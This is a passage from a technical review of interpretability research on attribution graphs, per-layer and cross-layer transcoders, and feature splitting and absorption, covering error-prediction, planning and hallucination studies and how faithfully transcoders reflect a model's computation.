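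In a graph with a replacement score of 0.37, 63% of the influence starts at error nodes, so most of it has no known origin. In one case, the model refused a request for password-stealing software that was disguised with odd capitals and spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

A large error share also makes it risky to compare groups of graphs. Transcoders tend to do worse on unusual text, and models may also make more mistakes on it. Graphs for wrong answers could differ from graphs for correct answers only because the transcoders make larger errors, so researchers should report both scores for each group.

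A graph with few errors can still omit the important step. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph linked the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(b)" but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer, because that step depended on where the model attended. Graphs also show only active features by default. In the same model, features for known entities suppress features for "can't answer", so explaining a made-up answer may require finding out why a feature was inactive.

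### Predicting reasoning errors

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested whether graph properties can identify mistakes in a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct evaluate Boolean expressions (combinations of "true" and "false") and arithmetic expressions, and answer school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset.

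A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether each step was correct. For the two artificial tasks, Zhao and colleagues also checked the steps with a program and kept only those where both methods agreed. They discarded every step after the first mistake, because it's unclear whether a valid calculation that uses an earlier wrong number should count as correct. Mistakes made up 0.2% of the remaining Boolean steps, 1.2% of the arithmetic steps and 6.6% of the GSM8K steps.

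They trained a per-layer transcoder with 131,072 features for each MLP block, built a graph at the last token of every step, and summarised it with three groups of properties:

- overall statistics, such as the number of nodes and the probability of the most likely next token
- node statistics, such as the features' activations, their distribution over layers and the influence of error nodes
- the graph's shape, such as its density (the share of possible edges that exist) and path lengths

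Zhao and colleagues trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, to predict from these properties whether the step was wrong. They compared it with scores based on the language model's output probabilities, measures of how the model's internal activity changes from layer to layer, and probes (small classifiers) trained on that activity. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a method rates a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so guessing scores 50%.

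| Method | Boolean (%) | Arithmetic (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| Two-layer probe | 53.6 | 54.4 | 56.0 |
| Graph classifier, trained on the same task | 75.9 | 92.5 | 70.2 |
| Graph classifier, trained on Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Graph classifier, trained on arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Graph classifier, trained on GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
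| Graph classifier, trained on all three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

The graph classifier beat every baseline when Zhao and colleagues trained and tested it on the same task. But to catch 95% of the arithmetic mistakes, it would also have to flag 37% of the correct steps. Among 10,000 steps, it would flag about 114 real mistakes and 3,700 correct steps.

Classifiers trained on one task also transferred poorly to others. One trained on Boolean steps did worse than guessing on GSM8K, so some properties that go with mistakes in one task must go with correct steps in the other. Training on all three tasks worked better, but this only shows that one classifier can learn several patterns. These results give little evidence of a general pattern for faulty reasoning.

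The graph's shape seems to contribute least to predicting correctness. On arithmetic, AUROC fell from 92.5% to 90.9% without the shape properties, to 89.6% without the overall statistics and to 88.3% without the node statistics. These drops may understate each group's value because the groups overlap. Training a classifier on the shape properties alone would show how predictive they are.

The comparison with the probes is also hard to interpret, because the probes barely beat guessing even though the graphs come from the same internal activity. On two of the three tasks, the probes did best on the token embeddings, before the model had processed anything. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activity over all tokens in a step, which may have hidden much of the signal, though they report that using only the last token was slightly worse.

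### Difficulty and length

A property of a graph can predict mistakes without contributing to them. Models make more mistakes on harder problems, which often have longer prompts and therefore larger graphs. In the arithmetic task, the share of correct final answers fell from 94.8% with three operators to 52.8% with ten, so a classifier that only estimated the number of operators should beat guessing.

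Zhao and colleagues partly controlled for this by testing the methods separately on arithmetic expressions with five, seven and ten operators. The graph classifier kept its advantage at each level. Because the expressions use single-digit numbers, those with the same number of operators are also about the same length. The separate tests don't control for the position of the step or the amount of text the model has already written, and they report no similar comparison for GSM8K.

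Length is a particular concern for GSM8K because the total number of active features clearly differed between correct and incorrect steps. These transcoders use TopK with 128 features per token and layer, so if the total covers the whole text, which seems likely, it's almost exactly proportional to the number of tokens. The classifier may therefore have learned partly from the length of the text.

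Another result suggests that difficulty plays a role. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with graphs built at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step in question. AUROC fell to 68.7% for Boolean steps and 86.0% for arithmetic, but on GSM8K it was 70.3%, practically the same as with the later graph. The earlier graph can't contain traces of a mistake the model hasn't yet made, so it must reflect something else, such as the difficulty of the next step or an early sign of how the model will approach it.

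Even the later graph mainly explains what comes after the step, because a model's output at each position is a prediction of the next token. If the model has written "7 × 14 = 96", the wrong number is already part of the input. The classifier may therefore be detecting how the model processes a mistake as well as how it made one.

### Correcting two mistakes

Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct mistakes by changing single features. For (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of first adding 7 to 14. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In a second example, strengthening a multiplication feature made the model treat a leading minus sign as multiplication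 by −1 and corrected the answer from −42 to −41.

These examples show that single features can affect what the model does next. But a last-layer feature acts almost directly on the output, so removing one for multiplication may only make the word "Multiply" less likely. The report of these two cases includes no comparison with other features and no count of how often such interventions fail. Neither intervention changes a graph property such as density or node count by itself, so they also don't test the properties behind the classifier's overall accuracy.

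### Hallucinations about images

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, looked for similar differences in answers about images. They used 150 answers that Gemma 3 4B gave to questions from HaloQuest, a benchmark for hallucinations (made-up content). Based on labels generated with GPT-5, 50 answers were correct and 100 were hallucinated. They summarised the graphs with five descriptors:

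| Descriptor | What it measures | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path depth | average number of nodes on a path | 3.138 | 3.129 |
| Layer span | number of layers a path crosses | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Token distance | positions between the two ends of a path | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Contribution entropy | how evenly activation is spread over features | 3.748 | 3.705 |
| Top feature's share | share of activation in the strongest feature | 0.050 | 0.053 |

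The differences in the last three descriptors were statistically significant but small. The entropies correspond to about 42 equally active features for correct answers and 41 for hallucinated ones. In hallucinated answers, paths connected tokens that were slightly closer together, and activation was slightly more concentrated.

A logistic regression on the five descriptors reached an AUROC of 68%. With only 50 correct answers, the uncertainty is about 9 percentage points either way, by a standard approximation. The random baseline scored 55% when it should average 50%, which also suggests the estimates are noisy. Damianos and colleagues call the signal modest and the results preliminary.

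The descriptor with the most weight was token distance, which probably depends on the length of the question and answer. If hallucinated answers were shorter, their paths would tend to be shorter too. Damianos and colleagues report no control for length or difficulty in this test. They also give no replacement or completeness scores for the two groups, so the graphs for hallucinated answers may have had larger errors.

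They did test their method by intervention in a separate experiment on image captions, where blanking out the parts of an image that the transcoders linked to a word lowered that word's probability. When the question was unrelated to the image, such as "What is 20 + 30?", blanking out the highest-ranked parts had almost no effect. This suggests that the links can identify relevant parts of an image, but it doesn't explain why the model hallucinates.

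### Testing features for latent planning

In a study of planning, Hanna and Ameisen show that a probe can predict a model's output from its internal activity even when the output rarely depends on that activity. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the activity at the end of the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at almost every layer. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced this activity with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the new animal appeared less than 10% of the time.

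They therefore require causal evidence for latent planning, which is planning that the model doesn't write down. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular word later and to choose earlier words that fit it. For instance, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" over "a" because it is going to produce "accountant".

Hanna and Ameisen tested this on 458 prompts with five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five models usually chose "a" correctly, but only the largest also did well on "an". The two smallest always chose "a".

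They then looked for planning features in the graphs. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the end of the prompt and either made the planned word more likely or had that word in at least five of its ten strongest example texts. When the models correctly chose "an", these features usually carried a larger share of the graph's total influence than when the models failed to. For "a", the relationship was weaker and reversed. A high share of influence from planning features is therefore not a general sign of a correct answer.

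Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the models used these features by setting the features' activations to zero on prompts where the model had succeeded. This lowered the probability of "an". Multiplying the activations by five on prompts where the model had failed made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect on prompts that called for "a", probably because the models choose "a" by default. Prompt length and difficulty can't explain these effects, since the prompt was the same before and after each change.

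In a control test, zeroing the same number of randomly chosen active features occasionally reduced performance, but strengthening them didn't improve it. In another control, changing the planning features while keeping all other features fixed had much weaker effects, which suggests that planning features work partly by activating other features that promote "a" or "an".

The results were similar for sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose between "is" and "are". This task also helps separate planning from general difficulty. Even the small models produced the right number when given the right verb, but when they had to choose the verb themselves, they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", which suggests that they could compute the answer but didn't use it to choose the verb.

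The evidence for planning further ahead is weaker. In rhyming couplets, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another at the end of the first line. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it didn't make the new rhyme any more likely than the original words did, so the models seemed to select a rhyme without adjusting the earlier words in the line to fit it.

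In a Spanish version of the article task, where the model has to choose between "el" and "la", changing the planning features had little effect because few were active. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the models may be less capable in Spanish. Alternatively, the models may plan in Spanish but the transcoders have no features for it, which would leave the plan hidden in the error nodes.

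## Cross-layer transcoders that skip intermediate steps

Error nodes mark where an attribution graph is incomplete, but a graph with no errors can still show the wrong steps. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are especially prone to this because one of their features can write to the MLP outputs of many layers. Draye and colleagues point out that such features keep graphs small, because a CLT can represent recurring content once. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), this also makes it possible to distinguish new features from those that earlier layers pass on. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) gives reasons to doubt that. In its experiments, which began as a one-week research sprint, a CLT represented a two-step calculation as a single step.

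### Joint construction and chains

Suppose the MLP blocks of layers 5, 6 and 7 all detect that a text is about contracts, and each adds a little to the same "legal deadline" direction. No block uses the others' output, so the three act like one large MLP block. Researchers call this cross-layer superposition, and a single CLT feature describes it well. If layer 5 instead writes a vector for "contract date", and layer 6 reads that vector and writes "deadline", the layers form a chain. An accurate description of the chain needs two features, with the earlier one activating the later one.

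Lange and colleagues suggest checking whether the layers write in different directions. They argue that if layer 5 writes a vector nearly perpendicular to what layer 6 writes, the two layers aren't just building up the same feature. But this check can mislead. Two layers could both read "Paris", with one writing that the country is France and the other that the language is French. Their directions could be perpendicular even though neither layer uses the other's output.

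Their causal test is more convincing. It removes layer 5's contribution only from layer 6's input. Layer 6 then stops writing the "deadline" feature if the layers form a chain, but still adds its share if they build the feature jointly.

### Why a shortcut costs so little

The usual CLT penalty for an active feature, $\tanh(c\,\|d\|\,z)$, grows with its activation $z$ and with $\|d\|$, the length of all its decoder directions concatenated into one vector. Suppose $cz = 1$ and the feature writes to one layer with a decoder direction of length 1. The penalty is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. If the feature also writes to a second layer with the same strength, $\|d\|$ becomes $\sqrt{2}$ and the penalty rises to 0.89. Writing to the second layer adds 0.13 to the penalty, while using a separate feature there would add 0.76. TopK only limits the number of active features, so it adds no penalty for writing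 to extra layers.

A CLT can exploit this only if features in an early layer can predict what a later layer will write. Shallow networks can approximate deep calculations, but they usually need many more units. This matters less for a CLT because the sparsity penalty applies only to active features, and a dictionary can contain thousands of special cases while activating one or two at a time.

### A calculation with two known steps

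Lange and colleagues set the weights of a small model by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The model has two MLP layers, a residual stream and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

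If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$ and $f = 0$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both neurons give 0. So $e + f$ is 1 when a XOR b is true and 0 otherwise, and $g + h$ does the same for c XOR d. Layer 1 has a single neuron,

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only if both XORs are true. Each of the nine values has its own dimension in the residual stream, so none of them overlap.

They then trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any layer-1 features. About two layer-0 features were active per input, and only eight of the 32 were active on any input. Four of these respond to the four inputs for which the answer is true and write the outputs of both layers directly. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false.

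The CLT had learned something close to a lookup table. One can write such a table by hand as

$$i = \sum_{\pm,\,\pm} \text{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3\big),$$

with one term for each of the four combinations of signs. The term with two plus signs is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. On that input, the model's own steps would take three active features, for $e$, $g$ and $i$. A single lookup feature that writes to both layers can replace all three.

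Per-layer transcoders trained on the same model also reconstructed everything perfectly, but the layer-1 transcoder had to produce $i$ itself. It read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and was active only when the answer was true, as in the real model. It could instead have learned a lookup table, because the residual stream at layer 1 still contains $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$.

The causal test shows that the model has two steps. If layer 1 receives zeros in place of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, then $i$ is 0 for every input. The CLT's prediction of $i$ doesn't change, because it depends only on $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$.

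### Whether matching outputs are enough

In an online discussion of the work, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on values other than 1 and −1. The handwritten lookup table mispredicts the model's output on at least one such input. For $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 1$, the real model computes $e = 2$ and therefore $i = 1$, although c XOR d is false. The lookup table gives 0, which is the sensible answer but not a faithful one, because a faithful description has to reproduce the model's mistakes. The trained CLT has different weights from this table, so it could give a different answer.

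Lange called the test interesting but replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method children learn in school, and no new input would reveal the difference in method. The reader still cared only about predictions, but the difference matters to anyone who changes the model's internal activity, since zeroing $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ changes $i$ in the real model but not in the CLT.

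Another reader pointed out that a single MLP layer could compute the whole function, and asked whether it matters if the CLT's circuit differs from the model's. Lange answered that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solved the task. A one-layer circuit can't show two separate steps, even if it always gives the right answer.

Output matching may not distinguish cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) from per-layer transcoders. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), the two performed very similarly when they replaced the MLP blocks of an image model, so their performance doesn't show which of them gives the right intermediate steps.

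### Active features by layer

If early features replace later ones, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) should have many active features in early layers and few in late ones. To test this, Lange and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer and 100 million tokens. On average, 12 to 15 features were active per layer, but layer 0 often had more than three times as many as later layers. They also trained per-layer transcoders under matched conditions, summing the losses so that all layers trained together. These transcoders had similar numbers of active features in every layer, so the imbalance isn't simply a property of GPT-2's activations.

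However, it doesn't prove that the CLT skips steps. An early feature whose content persists would also replace its duplicates in later layers and leave fewer active features there. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a persistent feature and a shortcut can look identical.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed results from a larger model, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Its method ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the 360 strongest on each token, so training determines how many each layer gets. This left 27.07% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.64% for an ordinary TopK CLT that keeps ten features in every layer.

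Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 active features, with a peak of 14.36 in layer 16. Reconstruction is also hardest in these layers. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of active features correlated at 0.85 with the error of the fixed-allocation CLT. Early layers received more features than expected given their low error, such as 13.8 in layer 3, while the last layer received only 0.90. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both deviations to the small penalty for writing to later layers, citing Lange and colleagues.

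The way Cross-Layer TopK ranks features could also contribute, because it multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If every decoder vector has length 1, a first-layer feature that writes to all 36 layers scores six times as high as a last-layer feature with the same activation, which writes to only one layer. The CLT is thus more likely to keep features that write to more layers, although training could offset this by making late features stronger.

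Zhuo and colleagues also trained a JumpReLU CLT, which had between 1.35 and 28.49 active features per layer, again with the most in layer 16. Its sparsity penalty counted only active features, so it didn't penalise writing to extra layers. If the lack of a penalty on shortcuts were the main influence on where features activate, this CLT should have had the most active features in the first layers, as in GPT-2 small. Reconstruction difficulty seems to matter at least as much. The shortage of active features in late layers is the more consistent finding, but persistent content could also cause it.

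### Contributions to the output and the MIT licence

Lange and colleagues next compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B built with a published CLT and with the per-layer transcoders from *Gemma Scope*. The prompts were memorised texts, handwritten examples and ordinary sentences from the internet. (There were 60 according to the text, but 45 according to a figure caption.) For each prompt, they added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, starting from the first layer. With the per-layer transcoders, the total grew roughly evenly with depth, but with the CLT, nearly all of it came from features in layers 0 and 1.

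Some of this gap arises because a CLT feature is counted at the layer where it reads, even if it writes mostly to later layers. The two dictionaries were also trained by different teams using different methods. The comparison therefore shows that the two kinds of graph can differ greatly, but it doesn't show which one is right.

Lange and colleagues examined how Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT licence, a widely copied software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with a probability of nearly 100%. The graph from per-layer transcoders contains features that promote forms of "sell" and features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote more such verbs. This suggests that the model combines ordinary grammar with some memorisation. In the cross-layer transcoder graph, the important features connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1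 that detect particular tokens or are always active, which looks like pure memorisation. They found no counterpart to the verb-list features in this graph.

They then tested whether the verb-list features are specific to this licence. The features activated at the expected position in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. Reversing the features' effect on the licence text made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". In an invented licence, the same change made words such as "publishing" and "printing" more likely.

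These results suggest that the features represent something general, but they are weaker evidence that the model depends on those features to continue the MIT licence. The features are in layers 22 and 25 of a 26-layer model and act almost directly on the output, so subtracting a vector that promotes present-tense verbs should favour other verb forms however the model normally continues the licence. Lange and colleagues concede that Gemma may use a lookup table here, in which case the intermediate features are artifacts of the per-layer transcoders.

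One reader found the comparison of contributions compelling but not the licence example, which might show only that this CLT missed one middle-layer feature. Lange replied that the example was meant to show this, because the loss encourages CLTs to miss such features, and that more case studies were under way. It is reasonable to predict from the toy model that CLTs will miss these features, but one example isn't enough to tell how often they do. In a large model, a lookup table might also need too many special cases to be worthwhile.

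### Proposed remedies

Lange and colleagues propose several changes to training, none of which they had systematically tested. One is to penalise large differences in L0 between layers, although this could force features to activate in layers that do very little. Another is to let features write only to a window of the next few layers. Shortcuts could still form within each window, but not across the whole model. In an 80-layer model, a five-layer window would also reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. They also suggest rewarding features whose activations follow those of real neurons.

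The remedy they consider most promising is to sum the decoder norms of the separate layers, as the original crosscoder penalty does, instead of taking the norm of the concatenated decoder vector. But a reader who tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how L0 varied between layers. The decoder norms also varied more, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

The tanh may explain the disappointing result. In the example with $cz = 1$, the penalty for writing to two layers becomes $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$. The second layer adds 0.20 to the penalty instead of 0.13, still far below the 0.76 that a separate feature would add. Applying the tanh to each layer's decoder direction separately and summing the results would make the second layer add as much as a separate feature. It would also remove the incentive to merge real duplicates, which is the reason for using a CLT.

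### Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too

When the two kinds of transcoder disagree, the per-layer version isn't necessarily correct. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a note presented as very preliminary, shows that a transcoder for a single layer can produce the right outputs by the wrong method. The example layer computes the absolute value of each number in its input, using $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these features.

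Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that detects $p$ as a whole and writes all three ones together. The real layer treats $p$ like any other input, but the transcoder can handle it with one active feature instead of three. Features like this appeared only when the training data repeated an input and the loss rewarded sparsity.

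A small change to the input reveals the error. Suppose the memorised feature writes $p \cdot \text{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$, which gives the correct output for $p$. If the first input rises from 1 to 1.1, the real layer outputs (1.1, 1, 1, …), but the feature writes (1.1, 1.1, 1.1, …). The Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output changes with each input, captures this difference. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the memorised feature disappeared. The same comparison would expose the shortcut in the XOR model. When the answer is true, raising $e$ by 0.1 raises $i$ by 0.1 in the real model but does not change the CLT's prediction.

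The Jacobians of real transcoders match those of the MLP blocks they replace poorly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a per-layer transcoder and the MLP block at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Features that closely resemble a single neuron account for nearly all of this similarity, and the remaining features reach only about 0.05 on their own. The 0.3 is hard to judge because Olah expects superposition to blur the real Jacobian and doesn't think a transcoder should match it exactly. The 0.05 is more worrying because it suggests that those features capture little of how the block responds to small changes in its input, even if they help reconstruct its output.

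The paper also examines addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which earlier work traced to 28 neurons in layer 18. A per-layer transcoder for that layer has 87 features that write to the same part of the output space, 63 of them closely aligned with neurons. Accuracy fell from 94.3% to 75.2% when those 63 were removed, and to 30.6% when all 87 were removed. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so the paper regards them as artefacts of training. But they apparently matter once the 63 are gone, so they may be redundant rather than spurious.

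There are also reasons to trust per-layer transcoders more than CLTs. Each per-layer transcoder has to match the model's real activity after a single nonlinearity, and Olah notes that this greatly limits how far its computation can diverge from the model's. A CLT feature may have to predict an output many layers later, so it has more room to compute that output differently from the model. A per-layer transcoder also recovered the directions of real neurons moderately well in the sparse language model that Korznikov and colleagues built.

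That sparse model could also provide the missing test for language, because its steps are partly known. In one example, 11 neurons across its five layers are enough to predict "eat" after a story about a hungry character who goes looking for something. One of them represents hunger, and strongly reversing its activation makes "eat" much less likely. A CLT trained on this model should have a feature for hunger between the words of the prompt and the prediction. If it doesn't, it has skipped a step the model uses.

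### Effects on coherence scores

When a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) skips steps, it makes the model look more coherent across layers than it is. Suppose a lookup feature in the XOR model writes to layers 0 and 1 with equal strength. Its norm coherence is 2, the highest possible value for two layers, which suggests that one feature spans both. But in the real model, layer 0 computes the two XORs and layer 1 combines the results. Functional coherence can't reveal the mistake, because every CLT feature reads from only one layer.

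The scores for attribution graphs don't reveal skipped steps either. The toy CLT has no reconstruction error, so its graphs would have perfect replacement and completeness scores. In larger models, skipping steps can raise the replacement score because that score favours short paths. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for their CLTs. Cross-Layer TopK had a replacement score of 0.617, compared with 0.577 for the fixed allocation. These results show that features account for more of the graph, but not that the model uses the same steps.

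*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports preliminary evidence from two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the layer where it reads, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. The paper takes this as a sign that the connections to later layers are unfaithful. But a feature that several layers build together may not resemble a single neuron in the first of them, so the correlation could reflect either joint construction or a shortcut.

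Per-layer transcoders tend to make the opposite error, splitting a feature that several layers build jointly into a separate feature for each layer. A finding that content spans several layers is more credible if it appears with both kinds of dictionary, though they could still share an error. The causal test can help where they disagree. For a sample of CLT features that write to many layers, one could subtract what the feature writes at its first layer from the input of a later MLP block in the original model. If that block then stops writing its part of the feature, it depends on the earlier layer's output, and the CLT has probably merged two steps into one.

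## Splitting, absorption and dependence on the training run

Two dictionaries often describe the same content with different features, which violates an assumption of studies that match features between layers. Each layer's dictionary comes from its own training run, and two runs can divide up a concept differently. This lowers the match rate even if the model passes the concept on unchanged. To measure this effect, researchers train several dictionaries on the same layer and compare them.

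### Splitting and absorption

Suppose a model represents an elephant with one direction for animals in general and another for elephants in particular. A small dictionary might have a single feature for animals. In a larger one, that feature might split into separate features for elephants, dogs and birds, with no general feature left, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a *Gemma Scope* dictionary for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, where one feature activates on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm to someone reading a single dictionary, because both features are easy to find.

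Absorption is harder to notice. The dictionary still has a general animal feature, but it stays off on elephants because the elephant feature's decoder direction already contains the animal direction. Chanin and colleagues show that the pressure for sparsity causes this whenever a narrow concept implies a broad one. Merging the animal direction into the elephant feature lets the dictionary reconstruct an elephant just as well with one active feature instead of two.

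Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption on artificial data built from four perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. When the four directions occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them. They then let the second direction occur only together with the first. The first feature now switched off whenever the second direction was present, and the second feature's decoder direction became a combination of both.

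Language models show the same pattern. In a *Gemma Scope* dictionary for layer 3, one feature seems to detect words that start with "s", but on "short" a feature for that specific word activates instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier uses to detect a starting "s", about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "short" feature affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues left its starting-"s" component in place and removed the rest, the effect was no longer significant. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

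### False breaks between layers

Suppose layers 10 and 11 hold exactly the same content. In one plane of the residual stream, the direction for animals is (1, 0) and the direction for elephants is (0, 1). Elephants have the vector (0.8, 0.6), and other animals have (0.8, 0). The layer-10 dictionary has one feature for each direction. In the layer-11 dictionary, the elephant feature has absorbed the animal direction, so its decoder direction is (0.8, 0.6).

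The elephant features in layers 10 and 11 have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.7 the elephant feature seems to disappear after layer 10. Matching from layer 11 back to layer 10 pairs the elephant feature with the animal feature, its nearest neighbour, at a similarity of 0.8.

Comparing activations suggests that the elephant feature persists from layer 10 to layer 11 but the animal feature doesn't. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens are about animals and 20 of these are about elephants. The two elephant features activate on the same 20 tokens, so they correlate perfectly. The layer-10 animal feature activates on all 100 animal tokens, but the layer-11 animal feature activates only on the 80 that aren't about elephants, so their correlation is about 0.89. This is below the 0.95 threshold that Balcells and colleagues used for GPT-2 small, so the animal feature would count as having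 disappeared.

Splitting causes a larger break. Suppose the layer-11 dictionary has five features for different kinds of animals, each active on 20 tokens, instead of one general animal feature. Each correlates at only about 0.45 with the layer-10 animal feature, so one feature seems to vanish and five new ones to appear. All five decoder directions may resemble that of the layer-10 feature, but a one-to-one rule can match it to only one of them.

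The numbers would be the same if the model itself had narrowed a general feature, as in the example of "bank" and river banks. A second dictionary for layer 10 can help distinguish the two cases. If it also contains the five narrow features, the distinction between kinds of animals was already present at layer 10.

Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by training a classifier for a concept on the best *k* features and checking whether adding one more substantially raises its F1 score. Running this test at both layers would show whether the five features together still identify animals. The test needs labelled examples of the concept, so it is better suited to checking a few important breaks than a whole dictionary.

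Absorption also affects measures of influence. If a later feature for zoos depends on the animal direction, the link starts at the animal feature for most animals and at the elephant feature for elephants. Someone who follows only the animal feature will miss the link in texts about elephants.

### Why training has several good solutions

Many different dictionaries can satisfy the training objective equally well. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* derives the condition for perfect reconstruction in a simplified setting where concepts rarely occur together. If concept $d$ has the direction $w^d$, an SAE without biases has zero error if and only if

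$$w^d = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,w^d) \quad \text{for every concept } d .$$

The condition restricts only what the features sum to for each concept, not which features contribute. When there are more features than concepts, many sets of weights satisfy it, including some for which no feature points along any true concept.

Sparsity rules out only some of these solutions. Suppose the activity in one plane is spread evenly over all directions, and a dictionary covers the plane with three features 120 degrees apart. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives another dictionary with the same average error and sparsity. Each rotated feature is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the original dictionary, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the match rate at a threshold of 0.7 is zero.

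Training can also get stuck on a worse solution. In an example from the same paper, a dictionary has two features for two perpendicular concepts. One feature responds to both and writes the average of their directions, and the other is dead. The total error is 1 when it could be 0, but no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces it. Runs with different starting weights may get stuck on different solutions.

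Even with a fixed dictionary, two equally sparse sets of features can reconstruct the same vector. Take the decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, and the vector (1.8, 1.6). It equals both 1.8 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) and 0.6 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8). Both reconstructions are exact and use two features, so they have the same L0. The second has a lower L1 penalty, because its activations add up to 2.6 instead of 3.4. If the encoders at two layers produce different reconstructions, different features will be active on the same content even though the decoder directions are identical.

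Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a condition from the mathematics of sparse coding that rules this out. A dictionary with decoder matrix $A$ satisfies the spark condition at sparsity $k$ if, for any two codes $f$ and $f'$ with at most $k$ active features,

$$A f = A f' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f' .$$

This requires every set of $2k$ decoder directions to be linearly independent, so $k$ can be at most half the number of dimensions. In a plane, the condition can hold only for $k = 1$.

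Song and colleagues adapt a theorem showing that two dictionaries have the same features, apart from order and scale, if both satisfy the spark condition and exactly reconstruct the same suitable data with $k$ active features. They argue that TopK training encourages all of these conditions. But real SAEs don't reconstruct exactly, and the theorem requires $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ suitable examples for $n$ features. That is 940,800 examples for 16 features and $k = 3$, and more than $10^{360}$ for 16,384 features and $k = 64$. Training may need far fewer examples than the proof requires, but the theorem doesn't establish how consistent real dictionaries are.

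### Agreement between random seeds

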